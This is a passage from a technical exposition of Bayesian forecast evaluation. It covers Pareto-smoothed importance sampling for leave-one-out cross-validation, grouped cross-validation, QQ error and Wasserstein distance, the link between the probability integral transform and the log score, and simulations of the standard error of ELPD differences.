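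$$p(y_i \mid y_{-i}) \approx \frac{S}{\sum_{s=1}^S 1/p(y_i \mid \theta^s)},$$

a harmonic mean, which the smallest densities dominate. If three draws give $y_i$ densities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.001, the ordinary mean is 0.067 but the harmonic mean is 0.003, and the third draw supplies 98 percent of the total weight.

Such draws make the estimate unstable because the full posterior rarely visits the regions where $y_i$ is very unlikely, and those are the regions where the weights are largest. The variance of the weights is finite only if

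$$\int \frac{p(\theta \mid y_{-i})}{p(y_i \mid \theta)}\,d\theta$$

is finite, meaning that the posterior without $y_i$ must not put too much probability on parameter values that make $y_i$ nearly impossible. For the normal model with known $\sigma$, three observations are enough. Now consider a study with one measurement per school, where the schools' true effects vary with standard deviation $\tau$ around a known mean and the measurements have error $\sigma$. With its only measurement gone, a school's effect could lie anywhere in the distribution of schools, and the integral is infinite as soon as $\tau$ reaches $\sigma$. When Vehtari and colleagues multiplied the results of a study of eight schools by factors from 0.1 to 4, the approximations agreed with exact leave-one-out at factors below about 1.5 and eventually failed as the factor grew.

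The estimate can still converge when the variance is infinite, but it can jump when a rare, very large weight appears. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) shows such jumps still occurring after 100,000 draws in an example with only two exponential distributions of different widths.

Their remedy is to model the tail of the weights. For each observation, the procedure is:

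1. Take the $M$ largest weights, where $M$ is the smaller of $S/5$ and $3\sqrt S$. With 4,000 draws this is about 190.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to them. Above a lower limit $u$ and with scale $c$, its density is $\frac{1}{c}\left(1 + k\,\frac{w-u}{c}\right)^{-1/k - 1}$, and the shape $k$ says how slowly the tail dies away.
3. Replace the $M$ weights, in order, with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, at probabilities $(z - \tfrac12)/M$ for $z = 1, \dots, M$.
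4. Cap the new weights at the largest original weight.
5. Use the resulting weights to average the densities $p(y_i \mid \theta^s)$, and take the logarithm.

The PSIS estimate of elpd_loo is the sum, over all observations, of the logarithms of the estimated leave-one-out predictive densities. Smoothing the importance weights adds a little bias but guarantees that the estimate has finite variance.

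The fitted shape, Pareto $k$, is also a diagnostic. The raw weights have finite variance when $k$ is below 0.5, infinite variance but a finite mean when $k$ is between 0.5 and 1, and no finite mean when $k$ is 1 or more. The working limit of 0.7 came from theory and simulations. The smoothed estimate improved with more draws at a useful rate below this limit, but too slowly to be practical above it, where the error estimates were also unreliable. In the current manual, the limit is the smaller of 0.7 and $1 - 1/\log_{10} S$, where $S$ is the number of draws. This gives a limit of 0.67 for 1,000 draws, rising to 0.7 at about 2,200.

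### When Pareto k is too high

A high $k$ is a particular problem when comparing distributional forms. The harmonic mean involves an average of weights, which tends to be too low when the draws miss the rare, very large weights. The estimated density is then too high. This can hide the penalty that a model should receive for outliers it cannot explain, such as when a normal is fitted to heavy-tailed data. According to the manual, a comparison can be biased towards whichever model has more high values of $k$.

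Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, measured this bias on up to 37 combinations of model and data, most of them chosen to be difficult, with 100 runs each. PSIS was accurate when every $k$ was at most 0.7. When any $k$ was higher, its estimate was usually too high, and on one model of count data the error reached 249 units of log score. Quadrupling the number of draws rarely removed a large error.

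The direct fix is to refit the model with each problem observation left out in turn and keep the approximation for the rest. In the radon example, only two houses had a $k$ above 0.7. In the 2016 paper's leukemia survival example, one patient had a $k$ above 1. The typical error of elpd_loo there was 1.33 with PSIS alone and 0.11 after a single refit.

Refitting can also be inaccurate, as Vehtari and Bockting found. A refit averages $p(y_i \mid \theta)$ over new draws, and if $y_i$ is likely only under a few rare parameter values, the draws may miss them. The total then comes out too low rather than too high. In the worst case, where the model was too narrow for its data, refitting underestimated the total by 78, and by 69 with four times as many draws. The study proposes the CV bridge, which combines the draws from the refits with those from the full fit and cut the typical error in that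 case to about 0.7.

Moment matching is meant to avoid refitting. Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2019), in *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling*, shift the existing draws so that their mean matches the weighted mean, which estimates the mean of the posterior without $y_i$. If that is not enough, the method also matches the variances and then the covariances, recomputing the weights and $k$ after each step. The loo manual lists it among its recommended remedies. In later tests by Vehtari and Bockting, it reduced one error from 61 to 1.3, but it raised others from 3.3 to 3.9 and from 2.2 to 3.7, and it often brought $k$ below 0.7 without improving the estimate. They now recommend it only as a check on PSIS when few observations have a high $k$. Even as a check, it missed errors of up to 2.6 in some runs, which would matter in a close comparison.

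When many observations are above the limit, K-fold cross-validation needs fewer refits. The forecaster divides the data into $K$ parts, often ten, fits the model $K$ times, leaving out a different part each time, and scores each observation with the fit that excluded it. The standard error works as before. However, each fit uses less data, and the random division adds noise. In the radon example, the typical error relative to exact leave-one-out was 2.87 for ten-fold cross-validation and 0.34 for PSIS. Another option is mixture importance sampling, which samples once more from a blend of all the leave-one-out posteriors. Vehtari and Bockting found a typical error below 1 in 18 of 35 cases with this method and in 14 with PSIS.

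Often the better response is to change the model, because a high $k$ marks an observation that is unlikely under it. Replacing the patients' white blood cell count with its logarithm in the leukemia model cut the typical error from 1.33 to 0.18 with no refits. In a regression on 21 days of data from a chemical plant, one day's weights had a provably infinite variance under normal errors, and Student-t errors made the computation more stable. On a set of cockroach counts, refitting, PSIS and mixture sampling all failed for a Poisson model, but came within about 1 unit of the right answer for a negative binomial model, which allows more spread. Someone who already knows that the Poisson model fits badly has little reason to compute its score precisely.

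### Several observations per person

Leaving out one record at a time makes sense if the task is to predict one more record like the others. But many data sets have several records per person, school or patient, and the task may be to predict records for a new one.

Suppose 20 commuters log five journeys each. Their personal averages vary around 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 10, and each person's journeys vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 5. If the forecaster leaves out a single journey, the same commuter's other four journeys give a fairly good estimate of the personal average, and the forecast has a standard deviation of 5.6 minutes. For a commuter who is not in the log, the standard deviation should be 11.2 minutes, twice as large, and leaving out single journeys does not reveal this difference.

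The choice of what to leave out can also change how much one model leads another. A simpler model ignores who made the journey and always forecasts a normal distribution with mean 30 and standard deviation 11.2. Leaving out single journeys gives the model with personal averages an expected lead over this simpler model of 0.70 per journey, or 70 over all 100 journeys. For a new commuter's first journey, the two forecasts are identical, so the lead is zero. If we predict all five of a new commuter's journeys jointly, the model with personal averages leads by 2.5 per commuter, or 50 in total, because it allows for slow commuters being slow every day.

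Leave-one-group-out cross-validation scores that joint prediction. It removes all the data $y_g$ of a group $g$ and computes

$$p(y_g \mid y_{-g}) = E_{-g}\left[\int h(b_g \mid \phi)\prod_{j \in g} f(y_j \mid b_g, \phi)\,db_g\right] .$$

Here $b_g$ is the group's own parameter (for commuters, the personal average), $\phi$ is the set of parameters that all groups share, and $f$ is the density of a single record. $E_{-g}$ is an average over the posterior of $\phi$ given the data without group $g$. Without the group's data, the only information about $b_g$ comes from $h$, the distribution of such parameters in the population.

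Treating records as separate observations can also make se_diff too small. If one model leads another by the same amount on all five of a commuter's journeys, the 100 journeys contain only 20 independent differences. Applying the formula to journeys gives a standard error of $\sqrt{100\,V} = 10\sqrt V$. Summing each commuter's differences first gives 20 totals, each with variance $25V$, so the standard error is $\sqrt{20 \times 25V} = 22.4\sqrt V$, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt 5$. Differences are rarely identical across a person's journeys, so the understatement is usually smaller.

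In the blog post *I am the supercargo*, Simpson (2018) warned that leave-one-out "can fail catastrophically and silently" when the data are not independent. He advised leaving out whole groups for grouped data and all future observations for time series. Pareto $k$ does not detect this failure, because it only checks whether PSIS has approximated the leave-one-out predictions well, and those may be the wrong predictions to evaluate.

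PSIS seldom works for whole groups. *Adaptive sequential Monte Carlo for structured cross validation in Bayesian hierarchical models* (2025) explains that a group's weight is the reciprocal of a product of densities, one for each record. If one draw makes each of five records ten times less likely than another draw does, its weight is 100,000 times larger. In Vehtari and Bockting's tests, PSIS overestimated the leave-one-group-out totals by 7 to 340. Averaging over $b_g$ with a formula or numerical integration before computing the weights reduced the bias to at most 0.38 in every case but one, a study with up to 120 observations per person. Refitting was also inaccurate for that study, underestimating the total by about 48, because draws of $b_g$ from the population were rarely near the values that fit the held-out person's data.

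A simpler option is K-fold cross-validation that keeps all of a commuter's journeys in the same fold. The loo package can assign the folds this way. Using ten folds of two commuters each requires ten model fits. To match the formula above, the forecaster should score each commuter's five journeys jointly and compute the standard error from the 20 commuter totals.

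## Quantile-quantile error and its mathematical relation to the log score

A difference in elpd_loo ranks two forecasts but does not show what is wrong with either. If the normal's elpd_loo is 9.5 lower than the gamma's over a year of commuting, the forecaster still does not know whether the normal's predicted journeys are too long, too variable or wrong only on the worst days. A quantile-quantile (QQ) plot shows which quantiles of a forecast are wrong and by how many minutes.

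### Building and reading a QQ plot

A quantile-quantile plot pairs the $i$-th smallest of the $n$ observations, on the vertical axis, with the forecast's quantile at probability $(i - \tfrac12)/n$, on the horizontal axis. If the forecast is right, the points lie close to the diagonal line where the two are equal.

For the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 used earlier, a normal forecast with mean 4 and standard deviation 4 has quantiles −1.1, 1.9, 4.0, 6.1 and 9.1 at the probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The observation 1 therefore lies 2.1 above the line, 3 and 4 lie 1.0 and 2.1 below it, and 10 lies 0.9 above it. Points that are high at both ends and low in the middle form a bow, which means that the data are more skewed to the right than the forecast. A bow that bends the other way indicates a longer left tail.

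Other errors produce different shapes. If every journey takes five minutes longer than forecast, the points form a line five minutes above the diagonal. If journeys vary twice as much as forecast, the points follow a line of slope 2 that crosses the diagonal near the center. Tails heavier than forecast give an S-shape, with points below the diagonal at the far left and above it at the far right.

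The middle of that S can mislead. Suppose journey times follow a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, and the forecast is a normal distribution with the same mean (30 minutes) and standard deviation (10 minutes). The 90th percentile is 40.8 minutes for the journeys and 42.8 for the normal, so the normal looks too wide in this part of the plot. The Student-t's longer tail shows only in about the longest 1 in 40 journeys.

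### QQ error and the Wasserstein distance

The QQ error condenses the plot into one number. Wolock, Flaxman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating distributional regression strategies for modelling self-reported sexual age-mixing*, compared observed and predicted quantiles at the nine deciles, the 10th to the 90th percentile. With $\hat Q$ for the quantiles of the data and $Q$ for those of the forecast,

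$$\text{QQ error} = \sqrt{\frac19\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left(\hat Q(k/10) - Q(k/10)\right)^2}.$$

Quantile-quantile error is the root mean squared vertical distance of nine points from the diagonal of the quantile-quantile plot. Wolock and colleagues chose it as an interpretable measure to use alongside ELPD because it is in the units of the data.

With an unlimited number of journeys from the gamma distribution, the normal forecast with the same mean and standard deviation has these gaps, in minutes:

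| Percentile | Journeys (gamma) | Normal forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.1 | 17.2 | +0.9 |
| 20 | 21.4 | 21.6 | −0.2 |
| 30 | 24.1 | 24.8 | −0.7 |
| 40 | 26.5 | 27.5 | −1.0 |
| 50 | 28.9 | 30.0 | −1.1 |
| 60 | 31.4 | 32.5 | −1.1 |
| 70 | 34.3 | 35.2 | −0.9 |
| 80 | 37.9 | 38.4 | −0.5 |
| 90 | 43.3 | 42.8 | +0.5 |

The signs trace the bow of a right-skewed distribution, and the QQ error is 0.82 minutes.

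Nothing beyond the 10th and 90th percentiles enters this figure. Adding more and more evenly spaced quantiles turns the average into an integral, and the QQ error becomes the 2-Wasserstein distance:

$$W_2 = \sqrt{\int_0^1 \left(\hat Q(u) - Q(u)\right)^2 du}.$$

If one distribution is a pile of earth to be rearranged into the other, $W_2$ is the smallest possible root mean squared distance the earth must travel. For the gamma and the normal, $W_2$ is about 1.6 minutes, nearly twice the QQ error at the deciles, because the largest gaps between their quantiles are in the tails.

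Expanding the square splits the distance into parts. With means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, and $\rho$ for the correlation between the paired quantiles,

$$W_2^2 = (\mu_A - \mu_B)^2 + (\sigma_A - \sigma_B)^2 + 2\sigma_A\sigma_B(1 - \rho).$$

Bioconductor's *2-Wasserstein distance calculation*, a documentation page for software that compares biological samples, calls the three terms location, size and shape. For the commuting forecasts, the location and size terms are zero. The correlation is 0.988, so the shape term is $2 \times 100 \times 0.012$, or about 2.4, and its square root is the 1.6 minutes.

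### How far a correct forecast misses

Even a correct forecast has some QQ error, because the quantiles of a sample vary. The number of observations below the true $p$-quantile $q_p$ follows a binomial distribution, so the proportion below it has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by the slope of the cumulative distribution function, which is the density, converts this error in probability into an error in minutes:

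$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat q_p) \approx \frac{1}{f(q_p)}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

For 250 journeys drawn from the gamma distribution, the standard error of the sample quantile is 0.8 minutes at the median, 1.4 at the 90th percentile and 3.6 at the 99th. It grows because the density in the denominator falls faster towards the tail than the numerator does. The quantiles that best distinguish the distributional forms therefore have the largest standard errors.

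On 250 journeys, the gamma, the correct forecast, has a typical QQ error of 0.90 minutes, from combining the standard errors at the nine deciles. The normal has a typical QQ error of about 1.22 minutes, the square root of $0.90^2 + 0.82^2$. A QQ error of 1 minute would therefore not be unusual for either forecast. With 25,000 journeys, the sampling error shrinks to 0.09 minutes, and the normal's 0.82-minute error is clear.

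Errors at neighboring deciles are also correlated. The sample median and the sample 60th percentile have a correlation of 0.82, so five points in a row above the diagonal are much weaker evidence of miscalibration than five independent errors.

### The probability integral transform

So far, every observation has had the same forecast. With regression or leave-one-out, each observation has its own forecast, so the horizontal axis can no longer show the quantiles of a single distribution. The usual solution is to replace each observation $y$ with $u = F(y)$, the probability that its own forecast gave to values no larger than $y$. This is the probability integral transform, or PIT, which Gneiting and colleagues trace back at least to Karl Pearson in 1933. Under the gamma forecast, a 40-minute journey has a PIT of 0.845.

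If outcomes really follow the forecast, and $F$ is continuous and strictly increasing, then

$$\Pr[F(Y) \le u] = \Pr[Y \le F^{-1}(u)] = F(F^{-1}(u)) = u ,$$

which is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The argument works whatever the forecast, so PIT values from thousands of different forecasts can share one plot. The QQ plot of PIT values sets the sorted values against $(i-\tfrac12)/n$. A point at probability $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, at most 0.032 for 250 observations.

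Forecasts that are too narrow produce too many PIT values near 0 and 1. The points on the quantile-quantile plot then fall below the diagonal on the left and rise above it on the right, and the PIT histogram is U-shaped. Forecasts that are too wide produce a hump in the middle of the histogram. If outcomes tend to exceed the forecasts, the histogram slopes upward. Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bars generally adequate, and note that a histogram makes small departures from uniformity easier to see in large samples.

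The LOO-PIT evaluates each observation under a forecast made without it, to avoid testing a forecast on data used to make it. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, show that LOO-PIT values depend on one another, so error bands that assume independence are too wide.

The PIT scale compresses the tails. Under the normal commuting forecast, a journey of 60 minutes has a PIT of 0.9987, and one of 100 minutes has a PIT about one trillionth below 1. Both points are in the top right corner of the plot, yet their log scores differ by 20. Converting each PIT back to a quantile of the standard normal separates them again. Mitchell and Hall (2005) point out in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC* that, for a normal forecast, this quantile is the forecast error divided by the forecast's standard deviation. Here the two values are 3 and 7.

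### Two kinds of calibration

Another way to handle changing forecasts is to average their cumulative distribution functions and compare the quantiles of this pooled forecast with those of all the data together. Agreement of that kind is marginal calibration. Uniform PIT values are probabilistic calibration. Writing $G_t$ for the true distribution at time $t$ and $F_t$ for the forecast, Gneiting and colleagues define them by these conditions, which must hold in the long run for every $x$ and every $p$:

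$$\text{marginal:}\quad \frac1T\sum_t F_t(x) = \frac1T\sum_t G_t(x), \qquad \text{probabilistic:}\quad \frac1T\sum_t G_t\!\left(F_t^{-1}(p)\right) = p .$$

When the forecast never changes, the two conditions are the same. Otherwise a forecaster can satisfy either without the other.

In the simulation described earlier, each outcome is normal with variance 1 around a standard normal "state of the world" $\mu_t$. Gneiting and colleagues describe a "sign-biased" forecaster who centers every forecast on $-\mu_t$. Pooled over time, both the forecasts and the outcomes are normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so the pooled QQ error is zero. But the forecaster's errors have variance 5, and the 90 percent intervals contain only 54 percent of outcomes.

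Their "unfocused" forecaster fails in the opposite way. It knows $\mu_t$ but mixes the correct distribution in equal parts with a copy shifted by 1, left or right at random. The distortions cancel, so the PIT values are uniform. However, the pooled forecast has a variance of 2.5 instead of 2, so its quantiles are too spread out. In their simulation, this forecaster's mean log score was 0.12 worse than the ideal forecaster's.

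On real data, one kind of check can also reveal errors that the other misses. Gneiting and colleagues evaluated three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind energy center on the border of Oregon and Washington, using 5,136 forecasts from each. The PIT histograms looked uniform for two of the methods, but the pooled quantiles still showed errors at low speeds. These errors arose because the forecasts gave some probability to no wind at all, while hourly averages below 1 meter per second almost never occurred.

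### The identity between log score and PIT

A short argument joins the PIT to the log score. Take a fixed forecast with density $f$ and cumulative distribution function $F$, and let the outcomes have true density $g$. An outcome falls in a narrow interval of width $dy$ around $y$ with probability $g(y)\,dy$. Its PIT then falls in an interval of width $f(y)\,dy$ around $u = F(y)$. Dividing the probability by the width gives the density of the PIT:

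$$\pi(u) = \frac{g(y)}{f(y)}, \qquad y = F^{-1}(u).$$

Each bar of a PIT histogram thus estimates the ratio of the true density to the forecast density, averaged over that part of the forecast. Taking logarithms,

$$\log g(y) - \log f(y) = \log \pi(u) .$$

The left side is the log score that the forecast loses to the truth on this outcome. Averaging over outcomes from $g$ turns the left side into the KL divergence, the expected loss. The right side becomes the same measure for the PIT values, because a uniform density is 1 everywhere:

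$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,f) = \int_0^1 \pi(u)\log\pi(u)\,du = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mathrm{uniform}).$$

Mitchell and Hall give the identity for individual outcomes, building on a 2001 result by Berkowitz. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (Wu and Griffin, 2026) states the averaged version. So the expected loss in log score equals the distance of the PIT from uniformity, and any fixed forecast with an exactly uniform PIT is the true distribution.

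If the ten bars of a PIT histogram are alternately 10 percent too tall and 10 percent too short, and the density is flat within each bar, the loss in log score is $\tfrac12(1.1\log 1.1 + 0.9\log 0.9)$, or about 0.005 per observation. Doubling the deviations to 20 percent roughly quadruples the loss.

Small gaps in an ordinary QQ plot translate into log score in a similar way. Let $h(u)$ be the gap between the data's quantile and the forecast's at probability $u$. It moves the PIT by about $r(u) = h(u)\,f(Q(u))$, and this makes the PIT density roughly $1 - r'(u)$, so

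$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,f) \approx \frac12\int_0^1 r'(u)^2\,du .$$

The QQ error depends on the size of the gaps, while the log score depends on how quickly the gaps, weighted by the density, change from one quantile to the next. For a normal forecast with standard deviation 1, the integral gives a loss of half the squared Wasserstein distance if the error is a pure shift, the full squared distance if only the spread is wrong, and one and a half times the squared distance if the gaps form the bow of mild skewness. The gamma and normal commuting forecasts differ mostly by such a bow, and the approximation gives a loss of 0.036 per journey, compared with the exact figure of 0.038.

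The identity also shows how to correct a miscalibrated forecast. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (Graziani, Rosner and colleagues, 2019) rearranges it as $g(y) = f(y)\,\pi(F(y))$, so multiplying a published density by the PIT density gives the correct one. In practice the forecaster has to estimate $\pi$ from past PIT values. Wu and Griffin show that the average gain in log score from such a correction cannot exceed the divergence of the PIT from uniformity, and that a badly chosen correction can make the score worse.

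For forecasts that change over time, the identity holds at each step but not for the pooled PIT values. With $\pi_t$ for the PIT density at time $t$ and $\bar\pi$ for the average over time,

$$\text{average loss} = \mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\mathrm{uniform}) + \frac1T\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\bar\pi).$$

A pooled PIT histogram shows only the first term of the loss. The sign-biased forecaster loses 2 per observation, and the pooled histogram accounts for 1.20 of that. The other 0.80 arises because the errors depend on $\mu_t$, which a pooled histogram cannot show.

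### Three worked examples

Suppose 99 percent of outcomes come from a standard normal and 1 percent from a normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and the forecast is the standard normal. The 90th percentile of the outcomes solves $0.99\,\Phi(q) + 0.01\,\Phi(q/10) = 0.9$, which gives 1.302. The forecast's 90th percentile is 1.282, only 0.02 lower. The 10th percentile is off by the same amount, the other deciles are closer, and the QQ error is 0.011.

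The ratio of the true density to the forecast density at $y$ is

$$0.99 + 0.001\,e^{0.495 y^2}.$$

On a draw from the wide component, the logarithm of this ratio is about $0.495y^2 - 6.9$. Since $y^2$ averages 100 there, the average loss on such a draw is about 44, including a small correction for draws near the center. One draw in a hundred comes from the wide component, so these draws contribute 0.440 per observation to the expected loss. On the remaining draws, the plain normal gains 0.007 per observation overall because it assigns no probability to the wide component. The expected loss is therefore 0.433 per observation.

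About one outcome in 180 lies more than 6 units from zero, and those outcomes account for almost the whole loss. In a PIT histogram with ten bars, the end bars would be 3.5 percent too tall and the rest about 1 percent too short. A divergence calculated from those bars would be 0.00015, because the PIT values responsible for the loss are within a billionth of 0 or 1. The Wasserstein distance, which includes every quantile, is about 0.77, roughly seventy times the QQ error at the deciles. A small sample might miss the problem entirely, since 8 percent of samples of 250 would contain no draw from the wide component.

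**A small shift on a wide scale.** Now let the outcomes be normal with a standard deviation of 100, and let the forecast have the right shape and spread but a mean that is 10 too low. Every quantile is off by 10, so the QQ error is 10. For two normals with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ whose means differ by $\delta$, the expected loss is

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 100^2} = 0.005 .$$

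Suppose a quantity is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100, and a forecast has the correct shape and spread but a mean that is 10 too low. Its QQ error is 10, its average PIT is 0.528 instead of 0.5, and its expected log score is 0.005 per observation lower than the correct forecast's. It would take about 1,600 observations for the correct forecast's expected lead in total log score, 8, to reach twice its standard error of 4. Measuring the quantity in different units could change the QQ error from 10 to 10,000, but the loss in log score would stay at 0.005. If the standard deviation were 10 instead of 100, the same shift would lower the expected log score by 0.5 per observation, a hundred times as much.

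**A forecast that ignores what is known.** The third example is the forecaster in the same simulation who ignores the known mean $\mu_t$ and always issues a normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Gneiting and colleagues call this the climatological forecaster, after forecasts of tomorrow's weather based only on historical records. Besides having uniform PIT values, this forecaster matches the pooled quantiles of the data exactly. The expected loss at a given $\mu_t$ is

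$$\frac12\left(\log 2 + \frac{1+\mu_t^2}{2} - 1\right),$$

which averages $\tfrac12\log 2 = 0.347$, since $\mu_t^2$ averages 1. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the average log scores were −1.41 for the ideal forecaster and −1.75 for the climatological one.

The pooled histogram accounts for none of this loss in the decomposition. When $\mu_t$ is 2, the PIT values crowd towards 1 and the expected loss is 1.10, but occasions when $\mu_t$ is −2 fill in the other side of the histogram. Sorting the PIT values by $\mu_t$ would reveal the problem, but only to someone who already suspected that $\mu_t$ mattered. Graziani and colleagues attribute the difference between calibrated forecasts of different sharpness purely to the information the forecasts are based on, which recalibration cannot supply.

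### Sharpness subject to calibration

The climatological forecaster is why Gneiting and colleagues recommend maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. At the wind energy center, the PIT histograms looked uniform for both the persistence method, which starts from the latest observed wind speed, and a model that used weather regimes and nearby measurements. But the 90 percent intervals from persistence averaged 7.5 meters per second wide, against 5.3 for the model. The model also had the better CRPS, 0.97 against 1.20.

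The principle has some mathematical support. Gneiting and colleagues prove that if a forecaster always issues the same distribution and is probabilistically calibrated, the variance of that distribution cannot be smaller than the average variance of the true distributions. They also show that this guarantee fails once forecasts vary. Suppose journey times are normally distributed with the same mean on rainy and dry days, which are equally common, but with a standard deviation of 10 minutes on rainy days and 2.5 on dry days. On rainy days a forecaster issues an even mixture of two normals with standard deviations 10 and 5, and on dry days the same mixture shrunk to half its width. The PIT values are uniform over all days, so the forecaster is calibrated, but the forecasts are sharper than the truth, with an average variance of 39 compared with 53. The forecaster is also overconfident on rainy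 days. A separate PIT histogram for each kind of day would reveal this, and the log score would favor the true distributions without any such split.

### Ranking forecasts by their quantiles

*Asymmetric Laplace distribution regression model for fitting heterogeneous longitudinal response* (Barbieri, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing between models of repeated measurements, such as a patient's blood pressure, by how close each individual's predicted quantiles are to the empirical ones. Comparing quantiles within individuals avoids some of the problems caused by pooling. Quantiles are also robust, so one mistyped reading cannot decide the choice, and a clinician can judge an error in units of blood pressure more easily than a difference in log density.

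However, choosing between forecasts by QQ error alone can select the worse one. The table adds a competitor to the first example, a normal widened until its variance matches that of the data, and one to the third, a forecaster who uses $\mu_t$ but always forecasts 0.5 too high.

| Outcomes | Forecast | QQ error | Loss in log score per observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent wild draws | Standard normal | 0.011 | 0.43 |
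| 1 percent wild draws | Normal with matched variance | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Varying known mean | Ignores the mean | 0 | 0.35 |
| Varying known mean | Uses the mean, 0.5 too high | 0.5 | 0.125 |

In both pairs, the forecast with the smaller QQ error has the worse log score. The widened normal is less accurate at the deciles but avoids very low log densities in the tails. The biased forecaster's error is easy to see in a PIT plot, and recalibration can remove it, whereas the forecaster who ignores the mean has no miscalibration left to correct. With only nine deciles, the QQ error can be zero even for a forecast that gives no probability to values beyond some limit, although its log score is minus infinity if any outcome passes that limit.

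Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu (2007), in *Comparing Density Forecast Models*, similarly judge the PIT best suited to checking whether one model is adequate, and the log score best suited to comparing models. Estimating the loss from PIT values requires an estimate of the density $\pi$, which requires further assumptions. When the forecaster subtracts one model's log score from another's, the unknown true density cancels.

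The QQ error is still the more relevant figure for some users. A commuter who only wants to know how long to allow to be late one day in ten doesn't need a better forecast of the one-in-1,000 day. The quantile loss, which Barbieri and colleagues use in fitting, is a proper score for the single quantile this commuter needs. If $q$ is the forecast's $p$-quantile, the loss is $p(y-q)$ for an outcome $y$ above $q$ and $(1-p)(q-y)$ for one below it, and the true quantile has the lowest expected loss. At the 90th percentile, the expected loss of the standard normal in the first example is only 0.00004 higher than that of the true quantile, while the widened normal's is 0.017 higher. In the third example, ignoring the mean raises the expected loss by 41 percent, from 0.176 to 0.248, even though the pooled 90th percentile is exactly right.

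## Simulation studies of the standard error

The formula for se_diff treats the score differences at the observations as independent. Users usually also assume that the error in the total is normally distributed. Neither assumption is exactly right. One can measure the effect by generating data from a known process, computing the true difference in ELPD and comparing it with the leave-one-out estimate. Sivula and colleagues did this for pairs of regression models and worked out part of the theory.

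### The simulated regressions

Each simulated outcome was the sum of a first predictor, a second predictor multiplied by an effect size $\beta$, and standard normal noise. The smaller model used only the first predictor and the larger model used both. When $\beta$ is 0, the second predictor has no effect and both models include the true model. The sample size ran from 16 to 1,024. In some runs, the team also created an outlier by shifting the mean of one observation by 20 standard deviations.

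For each setting they generated 2,000 data sets and computed elpd_diff and se_diff on each. They found the true difference between the two fitted models by scoring them on 4,000 fresh data sets of the same size. The error is elpd_diff minus the true difference. If se_diff is right, it should match the standard deviation of the errors. The PIT of the true difference, under a normal distribution with mean elpd_diff and standard deviation se_diff, should also be uniform.

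Both checks gave good results when the models clearly differed and the sample was large. With $\beta = 0.5$, the second predictor adds about $\tfrac12\log 1.25 = 0.11$ per observation, or 14 over 128 observations. At that sample size, a normal curve fitted the errors well. The same held in further simulations with 1,000 data sets each, including Poisson, spline and hierarchical regressions and ten-fold cross-validation. When $\beta$ was near 0 or the sample was small, se_diff was usually too small. The Bayesian bootstrap, which repeatedly reweights the pointwise differences at random instead of assuming a normal distribution, gave no practical improvement.

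### Models that predict alike

A simpler comparison shows what goes wrong when $\beta$ is 0. Suppose $n$ observations come from a standard normal. One model fixes the mean at 0, which is correct, and the other estimates the mean from the data with a flat prior. Both fix the standard deviation at 1. Let $z = \sqrt n\,\bar y$ be the sample mean divided by its standard error, so $z$ is also standard normal.

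The flexible model centers its forecast on $\bar y$ instead of 0. This costs it $\bar y^2/2$ per new observation, so the fixed model's true lead is $n\bar y^2/2 = z^2/2$. On the data used to fit it, however, the flexible model scores $z^2/2$ *higher*. Leaving out each observation in turn lowers its total by about 1. For large $n$, therefore,

$$\text{true lead of the fixed model} \approx \frac{z^2}{2}, \qquad \text{leave-one-out estimate} \approx 1 - \frac{z^2}{2}.$$

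The two always add up to 1. The further the sample average strays from 0 by chance, the better the flexible model looks and the worse it really is. Sivula and colleagues found the same negative correlation in their regressions whenever the models performed alike. (Their hierarchical regression was an exception.)

The pointwise differences vary mainly through the product $y_i\bar y$, which makes se_diff approximately $|z|$. The table gives the results for four samples.

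| $z$ | Estimated lead of the fixed model | se_diff | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 3 | −3.50 | 3.0 | 4.50 |

The error is $1 - z^2$. It cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so its distribution is strongly skewed. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt2 = 1.41$ and its skewness is $-2\sqrt2 = -2.83$. Sivula and colleagues proved that the skewness tends to this value when a regression gains one useless predictor. More data do not reduce the skewness. The median se_diff is 0.67, less than half the true standard deviation of 1.41, and se_diff is too small in 84 percent of samples.

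If the true mean is not 0, the error gains a normal component that grows with the sample size. Let $a$ be the true mean in standard errors of the sample average, and let $z$ now be the sample average's chance deviation from the true mean, in the same units. The error is then $1 - z^2 - az$. At $a = 5$, the flexible model has an expected lead of 12, and the typical se_diff of 5 is close to the correct 5.2. The skewness is still −1.1 and shrinks to −0.6 only when the expected lead is about 50, so se_diff becomes accurate well before the errors become symmetric.

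### Why no formula can be exactly right

Two separate problems affect se_diff, and one of them has no general solution. In 2004 Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved that no estimator of the variance of a cross-validation total is unbiased for every distribution. The reasoning needs only a little algebra. Let the pointwise differences $d_i$ have mean $m$ and variance $V$, and let any two of them have covariance $C$, which is not zero because the forecasts share most of their data. The variance of the total is

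$$nV + n(n-1)C .$$

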